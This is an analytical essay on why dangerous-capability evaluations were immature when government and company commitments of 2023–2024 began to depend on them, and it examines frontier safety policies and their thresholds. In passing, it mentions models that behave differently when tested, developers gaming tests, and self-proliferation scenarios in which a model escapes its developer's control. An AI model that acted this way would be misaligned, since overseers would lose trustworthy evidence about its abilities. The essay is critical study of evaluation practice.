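# Treating Immature Dangerous-Capability Evaluations as Established Safety Practice

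## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what would make it an established practice?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. AI companies, government institutes and specialist firms run these tests, mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. In red-teaming, a related practice, testers probe a model as an adversary would, looking for harmful abilities or failures. During 2023 and 2024, both practices moved from research papers to the centre of government statements and company safety policies, while researchers were still working out how to run the tests and what the results meant.

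### The 2023 proposal

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early account of dangerous-capability evaluation. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic, and several universities and non-profits. They argued that a general-purpose model picks up abilities in training that its developers neither intended nor foresaw, so a developer who wants to know whether a model can write working attack code has to test for it. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself and paying for their upkeep). They used "extreme" to mean harm on the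 scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

The paper proposes separate tests for what a model can do and what it tends to do. But its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer who can show that a model lacks these abilities therefore does not need to show that it will behave well in every situation, which is much harder. In the proposed workflow, the developer, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the model. Their results go into a risk assessment, which informs decisions about training, release, security and disclosure.

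The same paper warned that the supply of outside auditors was underdeveloped, and that too much faith in test results could lead companies to release risky models. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described the available methods as early-stage. It found that they lacked, among other qualities, a standard form that works across models and results that strongly indicate whether a model has a dangerous capability.

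Some researchers dispute the term itself. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, objects that writing malware is an application of general programming skill, which defenders use too, and that having an ability tells us little about the likelihood of using it. This seems right, and it is a reason not to read a high score as a forecast of harm. It is a weaker objection to treating a low score as reassuring, which is mainly how companies wanted to use the tests. "Capability evaluation" is also ambiguous. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that a regulator uses the phrase for a test of whether a system is safe to release, and a business customer for a test of whether it can do a job.

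### A leading test programme

Google DeepMind ran one of the fullest early programmes on its Gemini 1.0 models. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), summarises it in five domains.

| Domain | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Set hacking puzzles, with access to a command line, and asked models to spot vulnerabilities in source code | The strongest models solved some entry-level puzzles; all struggled with longer exploration and planning, and spotted few vulnerabilities |
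| Persuasion and deception | Put models in one-to-one conversations with human participants | Some successes, mixed overall |
| Self-proliferation | Ran models as autonomous agents on tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves | Not close to succeeding on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Gave models an incentive to reason about and modify the infrastructure around them | Models generally missed the opportunity unless they got hints |
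| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Had experts rate answers to 50 adversarial questions in each of the last three fields; set more than 360 closed-ended questions on chemical hazards | Models unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm |

The report calls these tests an early warning system that shows where safety work will be needed next, which is a much more modest claim than certifying safety. Its findings are also qualified ("most" tasks, "without hints"). The last row involves the longest inference, from answering questions to catastrophe.

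Google DeepMind followed up in March 2024 with a full paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Apollo Research, an evaluation start-up, rates it the best all-round paper on the subject in *An opinionated evals reading list*. So the programme is a fair sample of the best practice of its time.

### One test, from threat to decision

The self-proliferation test, for example, begins with a threat scenario in which a model acting on its own acquires money and computing power, sets up copies of itself and gets beyond its developer's control. Apollo Research, in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, put this step first because evaluators without a clear scenario risk measuring the wrong property. Evaluators may also miss a route to harm that a very capable model or a clever user could find, and then no test covers it.

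Evaluators choose a stand-in task because they don't want to run the real scenario. Full successes are rare and hard to count, so Google DeepMind's method divides a long task into ordered milestones. Testers start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone and run it a few times from there. Using a stand-in raises the issue of validity, the degree to which a test measures or predicts the real-world danger it stands for. A stand-in can be easier than the real task (no defender is trying to stop the agent) or harder (no human accomplice steps in when it gets stuck), so the test can overstate or understate the danger.

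The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training to get a model's best performance. Small choices can change the result a lot. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) cites experiments in which subtle changes of prompt format moved the accuracy of open-source models by up to 76 points. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to write out its reasoning made it significantly better. Anyone who tested GPT-3 before then had under-elicited it, meaning they got less out of it than a determined user later could, and they had no way of knowing. When a test suggests that a model lacks an ability it in fact has, the result is a false negative.

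Refusals also produce false negatives. Companies train released models to decline harmful requests, and outsiders rarely get a version without that training. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o on dangerous chemistry. Both were 70–75% accurate, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with 50%. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have judged o1 much less capable than GPT-4o.

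Even the score is less certain than it looks. An agent that can pass a milestone 30% of the time will still fail all ten of its runs there about 3% of the time. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what a record of only failures implies about an agent that gets many attempts. Let $p$ be the small chance of passing any one milestone, $k$ the number of milestones and $B$ the number of attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing the whole task is about $Bp^k$. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about $(Bp)^k/k!$, which grows much faster with the number of attempts.

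With four milestones and ten failures at each, it makes a large difference whether progress survives a failure. At 97.5% confidence, the chance of completion stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures wipe out progress, but for only 10 if progress survives. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in the world than it did from the testers' prepared states, and the test provides no evidence on whether this is true. Google DeepMind had also tried new ways of estimating success probabilities. According to Apollo's reading list, a 2024 check in which Apollo took part found the estimates poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often agents succeeded.

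An average pass rate can also mislead because it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows. A 50% pass rate might come from an agent that always solves half the tasks and never the rest, or from one that solves each task half the time. An attacker would gain from retrying only with the second agent. When there is no answer key, the result also depends on who grades it. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that the competence and bias of human and AI graders had become a research subject of their own.

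For threats that involve a human user, evaluators often need to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources, such as a search engine. A model could answer every question on a virology exam and still provide very little uplift if a textbook would have served as well.

Someone then has to decide what score is too high. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Companies set these thresholds in frontier safety policies, their published rules for testing models and acting on the results. A tester has to judge whether the number of tasks a model solved shows the ability described in the policy. Google DeepMind's summary table for Gemini describes findings in words but doesn't give a score that would have triggered action.

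The last step is deciding how to act on the results. The options Shevlane and colleagues give include pausing a training run, retraining the model, building a smaller one, restricting the release, and recommending against it. A false negative means the company releases the model without the safeguards it needed. A false alarm costs the company money, and Apollo expected companies to fight such decisions in court. Burden notes that evaluators must treat a model that is trained further after the test as a new model, so the old results may no longer apply.

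Once a decision depends on a test, developers also have a reason to pass the test without fixing the problem. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) gives the example of Volkswagen's cars, which switched to a low-pollution mode under laboratory conditions but emitted nitrogen oxides at about 40 times the US limit on the road. An AI developer could cause a milder version of this problem by accident if test questions leaked into the training data. A model with enough situational awareness might also behave differently during testing without its developer designing it to.

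### What would count as established

Apollo Research's January 2024 essay compared model evaluation with aircraft testing. Engineers test materials for fatigue, flexibility and behaviour under changing temperature and humidity, and the results predict how an aircraft will hold up in service. The essay described model evaluation as still "much more an art than a science". It used aviation to illustrate three stages in a field's development. In the early twentieth century, pioneers were trying to get planes to fly reliably at all. Between about 1920 and 1950, the industry and governments began to agree on basic standards. After about 1960, regulators enforced detailed rules backed by statistical analysis. By Apollo's account, only a field at this last stage is "ready for law", and tests for dangerous capabilities were still very young. Apollo sells evaluations and was asking for more funding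 for the field, so it had an interest in making this argument. But a firm gains little from telling customers that its product can't yet support strong conclusions, so I take the admission as sincere.

AI testing is harder than aircraft testing in one respect. An aircraft has to perform well within a known range of speeds, loads and weather, and engineers can test across that range. A reassuring capability evaluation has to support the claim that nobody, with any prompt or tool, will get the model to do a certain thing, and the range of possible inputs has no obvious limit. That claim may remain hard to support even after evaluation methods mature.

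The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter by researchers in the field, applauded Apollo's call but gently criticized it in comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Burden made a similar case at length a few months later. Psychologists have spent a century studying how to infer unobservable abilities from observed performance. They ask separately whether a test measures what it claims to (construct validity), whether it predicts later performance, and whether its results carry over to new settings. They also have tools such as item response theory, which plots success against the difficulty of each question to find the level at which a subject routinely succeeds. A policymaker would learn more from that level than from a percentage score alone.

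But the tools don't transfer unchanged. Item response theory usually gets its difficulty ratings from a large, stable population of test-takers, and frontier models are few and keep changing. Computer programs have beaten most people at a standard pattern-matching intelligence test since the 1990s without being intelligent in any general way. Evaluators in 2024 had little excuse for ignoring the older sciences' methods for checking a test, but those sciences could not supply a dangerous-capability test that somebody had already checked.

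Later work kept asking for much the same things. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, wanted consistent measurements that generalise beyond the laboratory and improve with use. In June 2026 Truong and Koyejo (2026), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, still found many evaluation results and comparatively little theory of how to produce and interpret them. From these accounts one can draw a yardstick. A test is established when it has:

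1. An agreed protocol. Two competent teams with the same model would set the same tasks, with the same tools and a similar effort at elicitation.
2. Repeatable results. Reruns and trivial rewordings leave the conclusion unchanged.
3. Known error rates. Evaluators can state how often the test misses an ability that is present and how often it raises a false alarm.
4. Evidence that it predicts the real outcome, as opposed to performance on similar tests.
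5. A rule linking result to action, written before the result comes in.

A test can meet some of these conditions and fail the rest. Two teams could follow the same protocol, get the same number every time and follow a fixed rule for acting on it, yet still be measuring the wrong thing. Wide use is even weaker evidence. Burden mentions the polygraph, which American police investigators often use although it is unreliable. Even if every frontier company ran the same evaluation before each release, we'd learn nothing new about whether it met conditions 3 and 4.

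The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet. Drug regulators can compare trial results with reports of side effects, and car-safety engineers can study crashes. Checking a dangerous-capability evaluation this way would require many real AI-assisted attacks, so evaluators have to use substitutes, such as experiments in which people attempt a harmless version of the task.

A test's maturity also matters much more when a model fails than when it succeeds. If an agent copies itself to a new server, even a crude test can show that it has the ability, at least in those conditions. A failure might be due to the model, the prompt, the tools or bad luck, and evaluators cannot tell which without known error rates. Apollo made the same point to the standards institute about searches that find nothing. A release decision based on a low score therefore needs a far more mature test than one based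 on a high score.

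## How did the commitments of 2023 and 2024 describe evaluations and red-teaming?

Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments and AI companies produced five main documents on testing frontier models. None described the tests as mature. The frankest admissions that they were immature came in October 2023, seven months before the commitments that most depended on working tests.

### July 2023: a promise to test

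On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The first was to red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders. The companies agreed that robust red-teaming is "essential" to commercial success, public trust in AI and protection against serious national security threats. In the next sentence, they agreed that evaluations, including red-teaming, are "an open area of scientific inquiry" in which more work remains.

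A practice can be both essential and unfinished, but then a lot depends on what people do with the results. In July 2023 the companies promised rather little. They would develop a "red-teaming regime" for major new releases, paying attention to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of giving models tools, including control of physical systems
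- models' capacity to copy themselves
- societal risks such as bias

The companies set no pass mark, and the red-teaming commitment has no rule for what happens when a red team finds something alarming. In the fourth commitment, they accepted that weaknesses may remain even after robust red-teaming, and promised rewards for outsiders who report them. In the sixth, they promised to publish reports that include the results of adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". This phrase comes closest to tying a release to a test, but the companies promised only to publish the results.

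The scope was also narrow, because the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. A company could therefore release another model as strong as GPT-4 without having to red-team it. The White House published a second version, the *Voluntary AI Commitments*, in September 2023, and 15 companies had made commitments by the end of October. This version compared new models with each company's own most advanced model instead, and it kept the sentence about open scientific inquiry word for word. But it now required companies to attend to the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is a bit circular, because a company needs to know something about a model's capabilities before it can decide which tests are relevant, and the argument for testing was that developers often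 don't know.

Some people at the signatory companies were more specific about the state of the methods. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published the same month, had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though a name on the paper did not imply agreement with all of it. The paper called the methods early-stage and said that testers at the time picked an undesirable behaviour and then tried "qualitative and bespoke" techniques to bring it out. It described testing exhaustively for everything a general-purpose model might do as nearly impossible. It also said that getting a new model to show its abilities was often an "art", and that shallow audits or red-teaming could create false assurance.

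They also cited a survey of 51 experts, 98% of whom agreed that leading AI laboratories should assess risks and evaluate dangerous capabilities before deployment. Readers could easily mistake this strong consensus that companies should run tests for evidence about how well the tests work.

The paper proposed four categories of assessed risk, each with its own deployment rules. The most useful category covered inconclusive results, where testers had found no severe risk in a model but had notable doubts. Developers would avoid giving such a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to risky parties, and would watch for new techniques that made it more dangerous. They might declare it free of severe risk after, say, 12 months without bad news. Under this scheme, a clean test result from an immature method would not be enough for unrestricted release.

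### October 2023: thresholds on paper

Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Six did so on 27 October. On the same day the government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain, which lists nine processes.

One of them, "responsible capability scaling", went well beyond the White House text. A company would decide in advance what level of risk it would not accept and which safeguards each threshold required. It would also prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were in place. The government called evaluations "a necessary input" to such a policy.

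It also described what a good threshold would look like. A company would define it through specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. In the next paragraph, the government wrote that nobody was likely to manage this for all the identified risks with enough reliability, given the "nascent science" of evaluation. It suggested three ways of coping:

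1. Use other evidence as well, such as surprising behaviour in exploratory tests, expert forecasts and information from other companies.
2. Set a safety buffer, meaning that action starts at a test result well below the ability thought to be dangerous.
3. Assess the remaining risk again once the safeguards are in place, because the safeguards agreed in advance might turn out too weak.

These are sensible, but the second requires an evaluator to know how far a test understates a model's abilities. Without that knowledge, the evaluator can't say how wide the buffer has to be.

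The guide's chapter on evaluation is equally ambitious. It recommends testing models before, during and after training, and again after release. It also says outside evaluators should get enough time, permission to train the model further and, where possible, a version without its safety measures, because refusals can hide abilities. The last practice it lists is supporting the science of evaluation. The government wrote that accepted evaluation methods did not yet exist for many relevant properties of models, and that it was unclear "how reliable or predictive" the current methods were.

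The British officials conceded that many properties lacked an agreed protocol, and they left three more of the five conditions for an established test in doubt: repeatability, error rates and predictive power. The fifth, a rule for acting on the result, was the only one a company could meet simply by deciding to. A frontier safety policy written in 2023 could therefore look complete, with thresholds and matching safeguards, while the measurements it relied on were still missing.

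The day before, the UK government had published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, on which researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Paul Christiano had commented. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the paper found that safety testing was ad hoc, without established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices.

Neither paper was government policy. The UK government presented the list of processes as a "potential menu", left companies to judge which applied to them, and warned that some of the measures might not be technically feasible. Given these caveats, it is hard to accuse the government of overselling the methods.

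### A legal duty to report

Three days later, President Biden signed an order that gave testing a place in US law. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) sets out the principle that AI must be safe and secure, which it says requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". Existing tests largely lacked these qualities. Biden presented such evaluations as a need and told government agencies to meet it.

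The order defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. These flaws might be discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour or risks of misuse. The definition specifies no minimum effort, method or criterion for success, so it would seem to cover both an afternoon of organised attempts to get racist remarks from a chatbot and months of work by weapons experts.

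The timetable put reporting ahead of guidance. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to issue guidelines for the red-teaming behind those reports. Until NIST had done so, companies were to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four subjects:

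- lowering the barriers to biological weapons for people outside governments
- discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication

WFDD (2023), a radio station, reported that companies ran their own red-teaming at the time. Because the interim rule asked for the results of "any" testing, a company that had run no tests on these subjects had nothing to hand over. The reporting duty also didn't stop a company from releasing a model with alarming results. The government would learn what the company had learned, which is useful even when the tests are crude, provided that officials don't treat a missing report or a low score as proof of safety.

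Biden's drafters also avoided using capability tests to decide which companies had to report. The duty formally applied to "dual-use foundation models", a category that includes models with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Somebody would have to evaluate a model to know whether it belonged. As a stopgap, the order set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations of computing power used in training, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, but people can agree on the number and calculate it before the model exists.

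President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). A 2026 order provides for voluntary government testing before release, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

At Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the main AI developers and agreed on a short statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They said it was critical to assess new models rigorously before and after deployment, including by evaluating them for potentially harmful capabilities. They noted that comprehensive and effective evaluation was "a complex technical challenge". Governments planned to work together to develop best practices "in this emerging area" and to develop shared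 standards "in due course".

The statement also includes a deadline. The UK had just launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models, and the institute's first milestone was to build an evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, some of them due in 2024. The deadline was based on the companies' release plans, and the scientific work had to fit it. The chairs of the previous day's discussions had insisted that the promise of benefits was no reason to "skip or rush" testing, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries*.

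People in the industry saw the gap too. Chris Meserole, who ran the industry body Frontier Model Forum, praised the summit in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) and said he now wanted to see "clear standards and best practices for frontier AI safety", which suggests that these were still lacking in November 2023.

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the White House announcement, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In it, the companies affirmed their commitment to "implement current best practices", the first of which is internal and external red-teaming "for severe and novel threats".

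Seven more items follow, and they match the other seven White House commitments in the same order: sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report problems, labelling AI-generated content, publishing reports, researching societal risks, and using AI on the world's great challenges. In July 2023, companies had promised to develop a red-teaming regime in an open area of inquiry, and by May 2024 the same promise was listed as a current best practice.

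One should probably read less into this than the bare comparison suggests. Using AI to tackle the world's problems is a goal rather than a best practice in the engineering sense, so the drafters seem to have used the phrase as a convenient label for promises that companies had already made. Elsewhere in the same text, the companies promised to take account of "emerging best practice". They also did not claim that red-teaming finds the problems it is meant to find.

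But the caveat did change. In both American versions, it appeared beside the promise to red-team, so a reader would learn that the tests were unfinished. The Seoul text instead refers to "the evolving state of the science in this area" to explain why the companies' approaches may change later, with public notice and reasons, which makes it less clear to a reader that the tests themselves are unfinished.

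Meanwhile the duties had become much heavier. Each company promised to:

- publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025
- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated
- assess whether a model had breached them, and monitor how close it was
- develop or deploy further only if it assessed that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds
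- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep risks below them

This is an if-then commitment, a promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a threshold. The drafters let companies define thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, and added, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

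"Should" is probably an instruction to the companies to choose thresholds that somebody can check, since it comes straight after the list of ways to define one, though it could be a prediction that the assessments will work. Following that instruction would be difficult. A score of 80% on a fixed set of questions is an easy threshold to check, while a threshold such as the model giving a novice serious help in making a weapon is closer to the actual danger. To set a threshold that is both easy to check and close to the danger, a company needs evidence that connects the score to the danger. Seven months before co-hosting the Seoul summit, the UK government wrote that a set of testable observations was unlikely to cover all the identified risks reliably enough. The Seoul text does not include the government's suggestion of safety buffers, although monitoring how close a model is to a threshold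 could serve some of the same purpose.

More organisations joined later, according to the landing page of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated in February 2025.

### What the announcements kept

Most people who heard of these documents did so through announcements. The White House issued a fact sheet in July 2023, which AGORA archived as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It issued another, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with the executive order. The UK government issued press releases with the other three documents: *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a separate release (2023) at the close of the Bletchley summit, and *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle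 East* from Seoul.

| Occasion | Wording in the document | Wording in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Evaluation is "an open area of scientific inquiry" | Testing "guards against" some of the most significant risks |
| UK processes, October 2023 | The science of evaluation is "nascent" | Safety best practices "have not yet been established" |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Testing "will help ensure" that systems function as intended | The measures "will ensure" that systems are safe before release |
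| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Evaluation is "a complex technical challenge" | A "ground-breaking plan" for testing models "to ensure AI safety" |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The science is "evolving" | Companies will publish how they "will measure risks" |

The American fact sheets overstated the most. In the July commitments, the companies agreed that red-teaming was essential for guarding against threats, which means that it is necessary, not that it works. The White House wrote in its fact sheet that testing does guard against them. The October fact sheet went further. It said that requiring companies to notify the government of training runs and share test results would "ensure" safety before release, but neither requirement can make a model safe. It also said that NIST would set "rigorous standards" for red-teaming, although the order itself had asked for guidelines and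 procedures.

Press and law-firm coverage gave much the same impression. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the commitments were meant to ensure that products are safe. They noted that the companies had not specified who would audit the technology, but did not mention that the methods were unfinished. In *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), the law firm WilmerHale explained red-teaming as a "term of art" for something many AI companies already did, which was accurate but could suggest a settled procedure.

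British officials were more careful in October, when they kept the caveat in their press release and gave it as the reason for publishing the list of processes. At the summit a week later, the emphasis moved to who does the testing. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the world should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework", according to the Inquirer's *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. That was a fair complaint, but independent testers also need standards for judging models, and these did not yet exist. Four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

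In the Seoul press release, neither Sunak nor his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, mentioned any limits of the tests. South Korea's Minister Lee was confident that the commitments would become "a best practice" in the global industry. Anna Makanju of OpenAI made the clearest reference to unfinished science when she welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". Tom Lue of Google DeepMind said that the commitments "will help establish" best practices, although the text his company had just signed described such practices as "current". In a closing statement to the summit, reported in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, Donelan did speak of deepening the understanding of the science that would underpin a shared approach.

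### Which promises needed working tests

The documents themselves don't support the claim that governments called these tests a proven science. The support for it comes from the announcements, mostly the American ones. The companies' promises make a better case.

Many of the duties make sense even if the tests are poor. A company can run evaluations, publish the results, give outsiders access and pay for research whether or not its tests measure the right thing, and doing so can help improve the tests. But a promise to keep a model's risks below a threshold depends on tests that work. If the threshold concerns a dangerous capability and the test misses it, the company breaks its promise without knowing and publicly reports that it has complied.

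The White House commitments and Biden's order depended little on whether the tests were valid. The British list described a process that depended heavily on valid tests, but the government did not ask anyone to adopt it. In the Seoul commitments, 16 companies did promise to carry out such a process. The text allows other kinds of thresholds, so the companies could in principle have written ones that did not rest on capability tests, but they would still have had to estimate the risk somehow.

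There is a good deal to support a more charitable reading, that all of these were openly provisional lists meant to get research moving. The companies promised in July 2023 to advance the science of evaluation, Biden gave NIST a deadline for guidance, and the Seoul signatories promised to keep investing in their ability to assess risks and define thresholds. "Best practice" often means only the best that anyone currently does, even if that is poor. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said in the UK government release that he expected the Seoul commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards. This is plausible, because a company that has publicly promised to stop at a threshold has a reason to pay for tests that can find it. Companies were also going to release new models whether or not the science was agreed. *Frontier AI Regulation*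 had warned that premature rules could entrench poor methods, but it still concluded that uncertainty should not hold up action.

This reading seems largely right for the documents of 2023, but it fits the Seoul commitments less well. In Seoul, the companies agreed to have frameworks ready by early 2025 and to make decisions under them, and the text does not require them to delay those decisions until the measurements are good enough. The wording leans towards caution, since a company may proceed "only if" it assesses that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds. Failing to find a danger should therefore not be enough by itself. But the text does not specify how strong the evidence must be, so each company would decide that for itself. It also has no category like the one proposed in July 2023 for models that pass their tests but still leave notable doubts. Each company would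 also set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

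## Where did the danger thresholds come from, and could tests show when one was crossed?

Three of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul to set danger thresholds had already done so. Anthropic (2023) was first, with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul signing. All three policies are built on if-then commitments, with tests that should give warning before a model has a dangerous ability.

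### The first three policies

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. In 2023 it placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 and named two abilities that would require the stricter ASL-3. One was giving substantially more help than search engines and textbooks do towards deliberately causing a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths. The other was showing early signs of autonomous replication (also called self-proliferation).

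Anthropic described a detailed test only for autonomous replication. It listed five computing tasks that should each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a program that spreads across a small network of badly secured machines, and another was to add a simple administration page to a piece of web software. A model passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of ten tries, each with a budget of about $1,000. Passing at least half of the tasks triggers the alarm. The test is quite sensitive, since a model that succeeds on 7% of tries has about an even chance of passing a task. But Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected them to change substantially.

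For biological weapons, Anthropic was still developing its tests with outside experts and had published none. It described "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the problem, including which threats are realistic and how to run an evaluation. The biological threshold therefore took effect before Anthropic had published how it would measure it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) grades models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories, though OpenAI described these levels as "speculative". An illustrative scorecard describes a test in which biology students write instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, some with only a search engine and others with a GPT model as well. OpenAI left the results as "X%". Google DeepMind (2024) defined seven "critical capability levels" but had not yet defined the tests for them, and aimed to have the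 whole framework working by early 2025.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Early signs of autonomous replication | Enough help for anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat ("high" risk) | Acquiring resources autonomously and using them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
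| Test | Five computing tasks, with an alarm at half passed | Sample comparison of students with and without the model; no pass mark | "Early warning evaluations", still to be defined |
| Timing | At every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Aim: at every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
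| After a positive result | Activate ASL-3 security, or pause training until it is ready | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | Write a response plan; if safeguards aren't ready, put work on hold or add measures such as more precise tests |

The companies gave themselves different amounts of discretion over how to respond when a test indicated danger. OpenAI would keep developing a "high" risk model without releasing it, and would stop development only if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Its leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Google DeepMind would consider "the overall balance of benefits and risks" (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*).

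Anthropic had the most detailed plan for responding to a positive test result. If ASL-3 security was not ready, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a new test, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would tightly restrict access to its weights and consider deleting them. The option to rewrite a test is reasonable, because a company with immature tests needs some way to correct a false alarm. But it also means that people inside the company will argue about whether to believe a positive result.

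### Anthropic's timing rule

A company can't test a model continuously during training, because serious evaluations take time and often require extra training. Anthropic therefore had to decide how far a model could advance between tests. It measured this advance in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train the model without any improvements in training methods. If a better method makes the same hardware twice as productive, effective compute doubles. In practice, the company would estimate it from a general measure of ability, such as how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

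The rule was to test at every fourfold rise in effective compute, with a safety buffer of six. Let $T$ be the effective compute at which a model sets off the alarm and $D$ the level at which it becomes dangerous. Anthropic aimed for tests with

$$D = 6T.$$

In the worst case, a model is just below $T$ at one test and does not set off the alarm. The next test sets it off when the model is at almost $4T$, which is still below $6T$. The remaining factor of 1.5 lets training continue while the evaluators finish their work.

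Google DeepMind's plan left less margin for error. Its framework called for a buffer of at least six, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But the company planned to test only at every sixfold rise. With a buffer of exactly six, a model that fell just short of triggering the alarm at one test could reach the dangerous level by the next.

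Anthropic's second rule, to retest every three months, covered improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. A model could be close to its fourfold retest and also have nearly three months of these improvements, so the buffer would have to be large enough for both kinds of progress together.

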